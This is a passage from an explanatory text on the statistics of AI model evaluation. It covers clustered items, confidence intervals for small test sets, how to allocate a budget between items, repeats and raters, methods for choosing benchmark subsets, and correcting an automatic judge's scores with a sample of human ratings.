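The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar results from the same source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other results and 1 if they are identical. With *c* items from each source, *n* items are worth about

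*n* / (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Miller measured how much the standard error grows when it accounts for related questions, using Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the full set gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It rose by only about 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

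In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether such losses can be predicted before an evaluation. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. For the small model tested, ρ was about 0.74. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five to ten variants per template reduces the variation by only about 2%.

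The problem is smaller in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The median ρ across 129 submitted systems was 0.034, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about the same precision as 26 drawn at random. Published results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. When nobody has published such results, the evaluator needs a pilot. Qiu's pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 outputs, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation, so a pilot is worth running only if the evaluator will reuse the estimate.

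When two models are compared, ρ should be calculated from the differences between their scores on each item, because a passage that is equally hard for both has little effect on the gap. Statistical corrections work poorly when there are very few sources. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals for 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects by resampling whole projects, only 53% of the intervals contained the true score. Evaluators should use as many sources as they can, even if this means fewer items from each.

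### Small test sets

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the average of many items follows a bell curve. This approximation can fail badly on small test sets. If a model passes all 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

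Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 passes out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 it runs from 76% to 99%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every true pass rate as equally likely, then updates this with the results. After *s* passes in *n* items, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution. For 20 passes out of 20, it also starts at 84%.

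Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The error is modest, and Wang accepts the approximation for sets of more than about 100 items. But the Wilson and Bayesian intervals were more accurate on small sets and take only a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the usual interval. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the items, did not correct the inaccuracy on small sets. For small sets with several questions per source, only a Bayesian method that modelled the sources gave accurate intervals.

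A test with hundreds of items can have the same problem if nearly all the outputs fail. The best agent in the 2025 Remote Labor Index passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. The usual interval is 0.5% to 4.5%, but the Wilson interval is 1.2% to 5.3%.

In a small comparison, the evaluator can use an exact sign test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split of disagreements would be if each were a coin toss. If two models differ on only five items, even a 5–0 split in either direction has a 6% chance, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With six disagreements, a 6–0 split is significant. At a *q* of 20%, a test needs 30 items to produce six disagreements on average.

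### More items, more repeats or more raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on new items, more outputs per item or more ratings per output. Each reduces a different part of the error. If the model answers each item *k* times and *r* raters score each output, the variance of its average score is

(*B* + *W*/*k* + *R*/(*k* × *r*)) / *n*.

*B* is the between-item variance, which comes from some items being harder than others. *W* and *R* are both within-item variance. *W* comes from the model giving different answers to the same item, and *R* comes from raters giving different scores to the same output. This version assumes that raters' errors are independent. Adding new items reduces all three parts, so it is the best use of money when suitable items already exist and outputs are cheap.

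Repeats become worthwhile when items are expensive to write. With one rating per output, and *W* including any rating error, the most economical number of repeats is

*k* = √((*W* / *B*) × (cost of a new item / cost of one output and its rating)).

Suppose a new item costs $40 to write and *W* is twice *B*, as in Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty. If an output and a judge's rating together cost nine cents, the best number of repeats per item is about 30. If an expert rates the output instead, raising the cost to $4.25, the best number is about four. Writing new items makes more sense if the evaluator will reuse them for other models.

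More raters are worth paying for when outputs are expensive. With one output per item, the best number is

*r* = √((*R* / (*B* + *W*)) × (cost of an output / cost of a rating)).

An agent run on a freelance project might cost $150, and an 11.4-minute rating of its output $9.50. If rating error has half the variance of the other two parts combined, about three raters per output is best. When an output costs eight cents and a rating costs $4.17, the formula gives less than one rater, so the evaluator should use one rater per output and spend the rest of the budget on more items.

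Repeats are more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. In a comparison, *B* depends on how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from item to item, which is small when the same items are hard for both. Wang found that within-item variance was usually larger than between-item variance when comparing two models. In one experiment, which compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified, the between-item standard error was about a sixth of the within-item one, so averaging 36 answers per item would reduce the total error to about a quarter. In that case, doubling the repeats helps almost as much as doubling the items, without requiring new tasks. It still doubles the cost of generating outputs, and eight repeats of a large agent benchmark can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

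Miller's sample-size formula also allows for repeated answers to each item. To compare two models, it replaces *q* − *d*² with *B* + *W*/*k*, where *B* and *W* now describe the gap between the models on each item. In Miller's main example, the models' answers have no random variation, and detecting a three-point gap takes 969 items. Miller uses a between-item variance of 1/9, but the paper's stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. A second example adds random variation and fixes the test at 198 items. With the same correction, collecting ten answers per item instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. Using the same 1,980 answers per model on 1,980 different items would reduce it to 4.1.

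### When people give different answers

Dividing a fixed number of human answers between items and people is harder for subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, because disagreement between people may be part of what the evaluator wants to measure. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated different ways to divide the answers, based on five real collections. Model A answered with the same probabilities as people did, and model B used those probabilities with 30% random noise. People and both models gave the same number of answers to each item.

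The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of human answers that would show that A was better. They measured whether each model's most common answer matched the people's, and how closely its whole spread of answers matched theirs. The table gives the smallest total that worked and the number of answers per item that gave the clearest result at that total.

| Source of the human answers | Most common answer: total | Per item | Spread of answers: total | Per item |
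|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For matching the most common answer, one or two people per item worked best in four of the five cases. The exception had 12 possible answers, so one person's choice was a poor guide to the most common one. For matching the spread of answers, the best number of people per item was always at least 40. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, advise spending on more items to test agreement with the majority and on more raters to capture the range of opinion (*Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026). They also warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too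 few.

The highest numbers of answers per item in the table are impractical because they leave so few items. A total of 1,000 answers at 120 per item covers only eight items, and 250 at 240 per item covers just one. So few items can work in a simulation that adds noise to every item, but one real tweet cannot represent all tweets about jobs. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to check their results by collecting new data. Their simulation also concerns models that predict people's answers. To estimate the average quality of a model's written outputs, an evaluator can instead use the variance formula, which usually favours more items.

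The simulation also treats answers to different items as independent, but in practice one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater lowers the scores of all of them. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), allowed for this using the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item on the same measure was 40, compared with one in the earlier simulation. The best number depends on how the researchers model the raters, so it is only a rough guide.

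Adding items does not remove the error that comes from having few raters. If raters' strictness varies with a standard deviation of five points, the average of three raters has a standard error of 2.9 points from this cause alone, however many items they rate. When comparing two models, having the same people rate both removes most of this error from the difference in scores.

### Signs that a comparison was too small

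A reader can check a published comparison by calculating the minimum detectable difference, which is about

2.8 × √(*q* / *n*).

If a paper doesn't report *q*, readers can use *p*(1 − *p*) instead, under Wang's rule. For two models that pass about 70% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, this gives 5.7 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Readers can't properly check a comparison published without either *q* or the item-by-item results.

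Even very large benchmarks can have too few items to reliably detect the gaps between models on their leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the number of items in a benchmark with the number needed for 80% power. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but that was too few for four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in its top ten. On four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few items. The 80% power standard is stricter than significance. If the required number of items is calculated from the measured gap, half that number is enough for a significant result.

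A surprisingly large gap on a small test is another warning sign. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe a case where 65% of all people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 25 people would find a significant preference only about 30% of the time. The result would be significant only if at least 18 of the 25, or 72%, preferred the better chatbot, so every correct significant result would exaggerate its lead. Card and colleagues also found that researchers were claiming improvements too small for their tests to detect reliably. On MRPC, a language test with 1,725 items, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, while the minimum detectable difference was 1.62.

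Error bars calculated only from repeated runs on the same items can make a small test look more precise than it is, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper, which presents a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for calculating its error bars this way. Error bars are also too narrow if they treat several questions on one passage as independent. When two models answer the same items, separate error bars overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them and can hide a real difference, because they ignore the precision gained by comparing the models item by item.

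Comparing more models also produces more false differences. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs will appear to differ by chance. One correction divides the significance level by the number of pairs. In *PolyRoute*, 55 of the 78 pairs differed significantly at the 1% level, and 48 still did after this correction.

Researchers sometimes treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two models are equally good. With 100 items and a *q* of 20%, a measured gap of zero has a 95% interval of about nine points in either direction, so one model could still be much better than the other.

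## Choosing a small test set to stand in for a large one

A random sample is the simplest substitute for a full test set, and an evaluator can calculate its precision before running it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways of choosing the items deliberately, usually using earlier models' results. Some claim that 100 chosen items, or even ten, can replace thousands. Later tests partly support this claim, but the methods are least reliable for the newest models, which often cost the most to test.

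### Random and stratified samples

A random subset needs no earlier results, and its score is right on average for any model. Studies of subsets usually report the average error, the distance between the estimated and full scores averaged over many models. For a random sample, this is about 0.8 standard errors. If a model passes 60% of a large benchmark, the average error is 3.9 points with 100 random items, 2.5 with 250 and 2.0 with about 380. A more elaborate method is worth using only if its average error is lower than that of a random sample.

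A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each part of the benchmark, such as each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. This prevents an unlucky draw with too many easy subjects. Suppose a model passes 90% of one half of a benchmark and 50% of the other. The variance of its score is 0.21/*n* with *n* random items and 0.17/*n* with *n* items split equally between the halves, so a score from 81 stratified items is about as precise as one from 100 random items. If the parts differ in size, the evaluator has to weight their averages as the full benchmark does.

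### Items that stand for other items

Anchor Points, a 2023 method by Vivek and colleagues, uses source models that have already answered the whole benchmark. It groups items on which the same models were confident of the correct answer, keeps the item at the centre of each group, called the anchor, and weights it by the group's share of the benchmark. If three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the items, and a new model passes only the first and third anchors, its estimated score is 70%.

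Confidence in the correct answer is only available for tasks with fixed options. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, therefore grouped items by which source models had passed them. They also developed a second version, because two items can share a pattern of passes by coincidence. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

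*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α·θ − β)).

Here θ describes the model's abilities, α describes how much the item depends on each ability, and β is the item's difficulty. If there is only one ability and an item has α = 2 and β = 1, a model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of passing. The chance rises to 50% at θ = 0.5 and 73% at θ = 1.

Polo and colleagues fitted this formula to about 300 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They then grouped items with similar values of α and β and kept one item from each group. A new model answers only those items, and its results give an estimate of θ. The formula then predicts the model's chance of passing each of the other items.

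This gives two estimates of the full score. One is the weighted average of the new model's actual results, as in Anchor Points. The other fills in the missing results with the formula's predictions. The final estimate gives the first a weight of

λ = *b*² / (*b*² + *v*),

and the second a weight of 1 − λ, where *b* is the typical bias of the formula's predictions and *v* is the variance of the weighted average. If the bias is three points and the standard error of the weighted average is four, λ is 9/25, or 0.36. Testing more items lowers *v*, so the actual results count for more.

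Scores estimated from 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items were off by about two points on average, and by no more than four points for all but one of 99 test models. A random sample would need nearly 400 items to match that average error for a model that passes 60% of them. The estimates are still too rough for close comparisons, because if one model's score is two points too high and another's is two points too low, the gap between them is wrong by four.

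Flash-HELM, from Perlitz and colleagues, saves money by first giving every model a small, coarse test and then giving only the leaders a larger one. If 50 models each answer 100 items and the best ten answer 900 more, the evaluator pays for 14,000 outputs instead of the 50,000 needed for every model to answer all 1,000 items. Perlitz and colleagues reported that such methods could cut the cost of HELM, the Stanford suite described earlier, by a factor of 100 with little loss of reliability in the ranking.

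A good model can drop out in the first round. If two models differ on 20% of items, the gap between their scores on 100 shared items has a standard error of 4.5 points. A model that is truly three points better than the one in tenth place would finish behind it about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping every model within several points of the cutoff. The method suits a search for the best few models, since the others receive only rough scores.

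### Choosing items by their content

Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks cannot work on a new or private benchmark until several models have answered all of it. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by selecting items according to what they demand. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. The method then groups items with similar demands and keeps one from each group. It also uses the results of the model being tested to estimate how the model's chance of answering correctly falls as each demand rises, and from this predicts how the model would do on the items it has not answered.

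Bean and colleagues tested the method on the Open LLM Leaderboard's 28,659 items, using the 95 most recent models. A cheaper version, *Scales++* Lite, uses a small trained program to estimate the ratings and covers the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. The table gives the average error in points.

| Items | Random sample | tinyBenchmarks | *Scales++* | *Scales++* Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
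| About 70 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| About 140 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| About 290 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| About 570 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

*Scales++* clearly beat random sampling only with the smallest subset, and by 570 items the two were equal. It did better on Humanity's Last Exam, which had no public item-by-item results. With 1% of the questions, its average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random sample. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points. That test covered only six models, so the advantage may not hold for others.

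### Predicting whole benchmarks

An evaluator can also skip entire benchmarks and predict their scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, but two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. The first factor is close to general ability. The second separates tests such as long-context and coding from others such as competition mathematics.

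Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores. It rescales the benchmarks, then estimates each missing score by adding an overall average, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a correction based on the two factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

They also looked for a few benchmarks that would predict scores on the rest. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five had an error of 4.55. Both figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because the same table of scores was used to choose the benchmarks and to test them.

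A stricter test used 27 models released after the data that BenchPress learned from. The median error was 9.2 points when the method was given one of a model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures are lower than the typical error on a benchmark that nobody has run, because they count each score the method was given as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 known scores and the method is given ten, then ten of the 30 errors are zero, and the median falls between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 real errors.

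Predictions this rough can still help an evaluator decide which benchmarks to run. BenchPress ranked 92% of model pairs correctly when their scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 84% when smaller gaps were included. A predicted score is a poor basis for announcing that a new model leads on a benchmark, because the prediction depends on the model having the usual pattern of strengths.

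### How small subsets compare with random ones

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether small subsets of a benchmark rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on each of three harder benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they split the models at random, used up to 300 of them to select items and tested the subsets on the rest. They compared four selection methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, against simple and stratified random sampling.

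For each subset, one study found the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked pairs of models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method could rank pairs that reliably when the models were less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 6 points apart on BIG-bench Hard (the study's abstract gives 4). Anchor Points did best at this size. On MMLU, ten items chosen by tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points, and ten random items needed 20.

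With 250 items, every method could rank models about two points apart on the three larger benchmarks, and random sampling was competitive with the rest. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points became the worst method, possibly because the groups of items its anchors represented were very uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half of the benchmark's items.

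Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a much weaker standard than 80% power, which means finding a statistically significant difference 80% of the time. If the models differ on 20% of items, a test of 250 random items meets the first standard when the true gap is about 2.4 points and the second when it is about 7.9 points. An evaluator choosing which of many experimental models to develop further might accept the weaker standard, since picking the slightly worse of two similar models does little harm. That standard is too weak to support a published claim that one model is better.

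Small subsets are worst at ranking models when the models are similar, as they often are in practice. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters each. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs differed by no more than five points, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 items. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could reliably rank only pairs at least two points apart, which excluded 21% of the pairs.

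These results help explain why earlier studies were more optimistic. Many measured how well a subset preserved the ranking of a whole group of models. A group that runs from very weak to very strong contains many easy comparisons, so the overall ranking can look accurate even if the subset misorders models of similar strength. An evaluator should check how a method performs on gaps as small as those between the models they want to compare.

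### When the new model is stronger

Yauney and colleagues chose their test models at random, so most had source models of similar ability. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, also tested what happens when the new models are stronger than the source models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, they used a random three quarters of the models as source models to predict the results of the rest. In the other, they used the weakest half to predict the results of the strongest 30%.

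One of the simplest methods takes a random sample of items and fits a regression on the source models' results to predict the full score from the sampled items. It then applies the same weights to a new model's results. The table gives the average error in points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
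| Random sample, simple average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, the regression beat all but one of the other methods at 50 items, even though its items were picked at random. The exception tried 10,000 random samples with the same regression, which reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning how items relate to the full score, and little from choosing special items.

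For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of a simple average, and using 200 items hardly helped. It was fitted only to data from weaker models, so it had no examples of very high scores.

Only the method in the last row, from Zhang and colleagues, was better on average than a simple random sample for stronger models. It uses earlier models' results to predict whether the new model will pass each item, then checks whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the model passes 70% of the sampled items, and the method predicted 66% for those items and 62% for the rest. The sample was probably about four points too easy, so the estimate falls to about 66%. If the predictions are useless, the correction is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the simple average. This makes the method safe, but for stronger models it reduced the error by only 13%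 with 50 items and 2% with 200.

In Zhang and colleagues' averages, a random sample with twice as many items beats every method for stronger models, but not for similar ones. For stronger models, 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, and no method did better than 4.0 with 50. For similar models, 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, while the regression had an error of 2.9 with 50. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the larger random sample beats every method even for similar models.

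This weakness matters most for new frontier models, the strongest that developers have released. Their outputs are often expensive, which makes a small subset especially attractive. But they may also pass items that every earlier model failed. Those items provided no information about how strong models differ, so the selection method may have left them out or given them the wrong weights. An evaluator who relies on such a subset could underestimate how much a new model has improved.

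### The case for selection methods

Polo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by also choosing items using only older leaderboard models and testing the subsets on the most recent quarter. The average error stayed at about two points. The subsets chosen with item response theory were also accurate on 40 models specialised for fields such as biology, finance and programming. In Zhang and colleagues' harder test, which used stronger models, tinyBenchmarks lost its advantage but was still almost as accurate as random sampling with 50 items.

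Dividing models by date is an easier test than dividing them by score, because many new models are no better than older ones. Bean and colleagues also tested tinyBenchmarks on recent models, where it beat random sampling with 70 items but did worse with 140 or more. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested the published tinyBenchmarks subsets on 17 models. The average error on MMLU was 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 for random subsets of the same size, but on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was 6.8 points, compared with 3.4. Selected items need the right weights, and a plain average of their results can be badly wrong.

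More recent methods use the text of earlier models' answers as well as their scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compare a new model's answers with stored answers from earlier models and predict that models with similar answers will have similar scores. They tested each model without using any others from its family. On a set of legal tasks, the best version, which combined this method with item response theory, reduced the average error with 16 items from 9.6 points to 5.0. With 64 items, the improvement was smaller, from 4.8 to 3.1, and on mathematics the simple average was slightly better.

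Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extended the method to models that had answered different items. They report matching the accuracy of a simple average with as few as one-eighth as many items. On their collection based on Every Eval Ever, the new method had an error of 7.0 points with one item per task, while the simple average had an error of 8.1 points with eight. The reduction in items is therefore largest where both estimates are poor. On their other collection of tasks, the new method with one item was less accurate than the simple average with eight.

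Some methods also need many source models to work. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested ten methods on models that process speech, with only 12 source models in each trial. With 50 items, scores from random subsets had a correlation of 0.86 with full scores, compared with 0.79 for regression and 0.93 for the best clustering method. A subset that reproduces a benchmark's scores perfectly also reproduces its faults. The full benchmark's correlation with users' ratings of seven voice assistants was only 0.85, and the chosen subsets did no better.

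Selection methods are most useful for repeatedly testing models similar to the source models. A developer could test dozens of checkpoints from one training run on 100 selected items each. For a new frontier model, a random sample of several hundred items is safer, and its error is easier to calculate.

### Fewer tasks for agents

Agent benchmarks have less room for cuts because most already contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, gives little information about which agents are better. In item response theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. The information is highest when that chance is 50%. It is still 84% of the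 maximum when the chance is 30% or 70%, but only 19% of the maximum when the chance is 5% or 95%.

Where the rule worked, it removed 44% to 70% of a benchmark's tasks, making the test 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. By comparison, tinyBenchmarks made MMLU 140 times smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell within the range, too few for a useful test.

The study compared selection methods across eight benchmarks and found that subsets preserved rankings better than scores. For agents whose scaffold did not appear in the earlier data, the best methods still ordered about 90% of pairs as the full benchmark did, but the best predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%. An evaluator can therefore use a subset to find the better of two agents, but should be careful about reporting the subset's score as the success rate on the full benchmark.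 When two agents are close, the subset will rank them correctly less than 90% of the time.

Some methods choose tasks without using any earlier results. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested 13 such methods and random sampling on ten agent benchmarks. The method that estimated success rates most accurately sorts tasks into categories by details such as software project, length and whether the description includes an error report, then takes one task from each category in turn. Using a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks.

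For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this method reduced the number of tasks from 500 to 100 and the cost from $225 to $47. The estimated success rate was within 0.8 points of the full result. That single result could easily be luck, because a random sample of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about four points and would come that close about one time in six.

Asgari and colleagues found more failures with a different method. They had a language model judge the difficulty of each task in advance, then chose the hardest. Of the selected tasks, 53% produced failures, compared with 27% of random ones. A developer looking for faults to fix would prefer the harder set, but its pass rate would be misleading as a score because the method selects for difficulty.

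### Choosing items for human raters

When people do the scoring, leaving out an item saves much more than the price of generating an output. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested ways of choosing translations and summaries for human rating. The best methods, all of which beat random selection, favoured items on which the models received very different automatic scores, items on which they wrote very different outputs, or items that item response theory identified as informative.

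The saving was modest, however, because Zouhar and colleagues still needed about 70% of the test data to get the same result as with all of it. If two models each answer 1,000 items and an expert rating costs $4.17, rating everything costs $8,340 and rating 70% costs about $5,840. The evaluator also has to generate all the outputs before choosing which items to rate. This adds little at eight cents per output, but it could cancel the saving for agents. Zouhar and colleagues also developed methods that predict an item's usefulness from the source text alone, so the evaluator can choose items before generating any outputs.

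Choosing items by automatic scores can hide faults that the automatic scorer misses. If it gives the same high score to sound legal advice and to confident but false advice, the item will seem uninformative, and human raters may never see it. Including some randomly chosen items gives raters a chance to find such faults. This kind of selection is meant to compare models with fewer human ratings. Deciding which outputs people should check after an automatic scorer has scored all of them is a different problem, with its own statistical methods.

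### The cost of building the subset

Bean and colleagues express the cost of testing *m* models with a selected subset as

*k* × *m* + *ℓ* × *N*

model calls. Here *k* is the number of items in the subset, *N* is the number in the full benchmark, and *ℓ* is the number of calls needed per item to prepare the selection. If nobody has published earlier results, *ℓ* is about 300 for tinyBenchmarks, because 300 source models have to answer every item. It is 16 for *Scales++*, one for each scale.

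At eight cents per output, testing one model on all 14,000 items of a benchmark the size of MMLU costs $1,120, and testing it on 100 items costs $8. *Scales++* rates each item on 16 scales, which would take 224,000 calls, or $2,240 at a cent each, so the savings would cover the preparation by the third model. tinyBenchmarks needs results from source models, and running 300 of them would cost $336,000, which would take more than 300 tested models to recover. For popular benchmarks, these results often already exist, and the preparation then costs very little.

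Comparing both methods with the full benchmark overstates their benefit, because a random subset is also cheap and needs no preparation. Even if 100 selected items were as accurate as 400 random ones, they would save only $24 per model at eight cents per output, and the evaluator would have to test more than 90 models to recover the $2,240 spent on preparation. If each output also needs an expert rating, using 300 fewer items saves about $1,275 per model, and the evaluator recovers the preparation cost by the second model. Selection therefore makes more sense when each item is expensive to run or score.

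For agents, the source results can be the main expense. If no records existed, running ten agents in full on the eight benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* would cost about $8,000, at the median price of $800 per agent. Cutting 44% to 70% of the tasks would then save about $350 to $560 on each later agent, if the remaining tasks cost the same on average as those cut. The evaluator would need to test another 15 to 23 agents to break even.

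### Leakage, saturation and rare failures

A small published subset is easier to leak into training data than a large benchmark, and each leaked item distorts the score more. If a model that would otherwise pass 60% of items has memorised the answers to 20 of them, its expected score rises by eight percentage points on a 100-item subset but by only 0.06 points on a 14,000-item benchmark. Using the same subset repeatedly also inflates scores, even without a leak, because a developer who keeps the version with the best score will favour models that happen to suit those items. Drawing a new random subset for each round of testing reduces both risks, as long as all the models in a comparison answer the same items.

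Leakage can also spoil predicted scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it recall some published results. They also point out that running a benchmark can reveal whether a model was trained on the test data, while predicting its score cannot.

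A test is saturated when models pass nearly all its items, so it no longer distinguishes between them. A subset can saturate before the full benchmark, especially if its items were of medium difficulty for older models. The selection may also have discarded items that were once too hard but have since become useful. In 2025, agents failed nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index, so a rule that kept only projects with pass rates of 30% to 70% would have left almost nothing. Many of those projects can now distinguish between the best agents. Polo and colleagues recommend updating the chosen items regularly with results from newer models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* advises running the full benchmark again after a major rise in ability.

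Small subsets also miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice on one item in 500, a test of 14,000 items will contain about 28 examples, but a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none. Clustering doesn't solve this, because if other models' results on an item resemble their results on hundreds of ordinary ones, an ordinary item will probably be chosen to represent the whole group, and a new model's unexpected failure on the unusual item will be missed. Evaluators who care about such failures should collect items designed to provoke them, run them all on every model, and report the results separately from the average score.

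## Combining a few human ratings with automatic scores for every output

Evaluators who validate a model judge usually compare its scores with human ratings on a sample of outputs, report the agreement and then use the judge's scores alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that this wastes the human ratings, because they can also be used to correct the judge's average score. The corrected average can be as precise as one based on two or three times as many human ratings.

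### The correction worked by hand

The judge scores all *N* outputs, and people rate *n* of them, drawn at random. For each output with both scores, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human one. The average of these gaps estimates the judge's bias, so

corrected score = judge's average on all *N* outputs + average of (human − judge) on the *n* outputs.

Suppose an automatic judge scores ten pieces of advice for tenants and passes seven, and a housing lawyer rates four of the ten. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

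| Output | Judge | Lawyer | Lawyer minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average gap is −0.25, so the corrected pass rate is 70% − 25% = 45%. This is lower than the lawyer's 50% pass rate on the four outputs because the judge passed 75% of those four but only 70% of all ten, which suggests that the lawyer's sample was slightly easier than the rest.

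One sample of four can give a poor estimate, but the method is unbiased. Suppose the judge passed seven of the ten outputs and the lawyer would pass only five of those seven. Of the 210 possible samples of four, 70 include neither of the judge's mistakes and give a corrected score of 70%, 112 include one and give 45%, and 28 include both and give 20%. The average over all 210 samples is exactly 50%, the lawyer's pass rate for all ten outputs.

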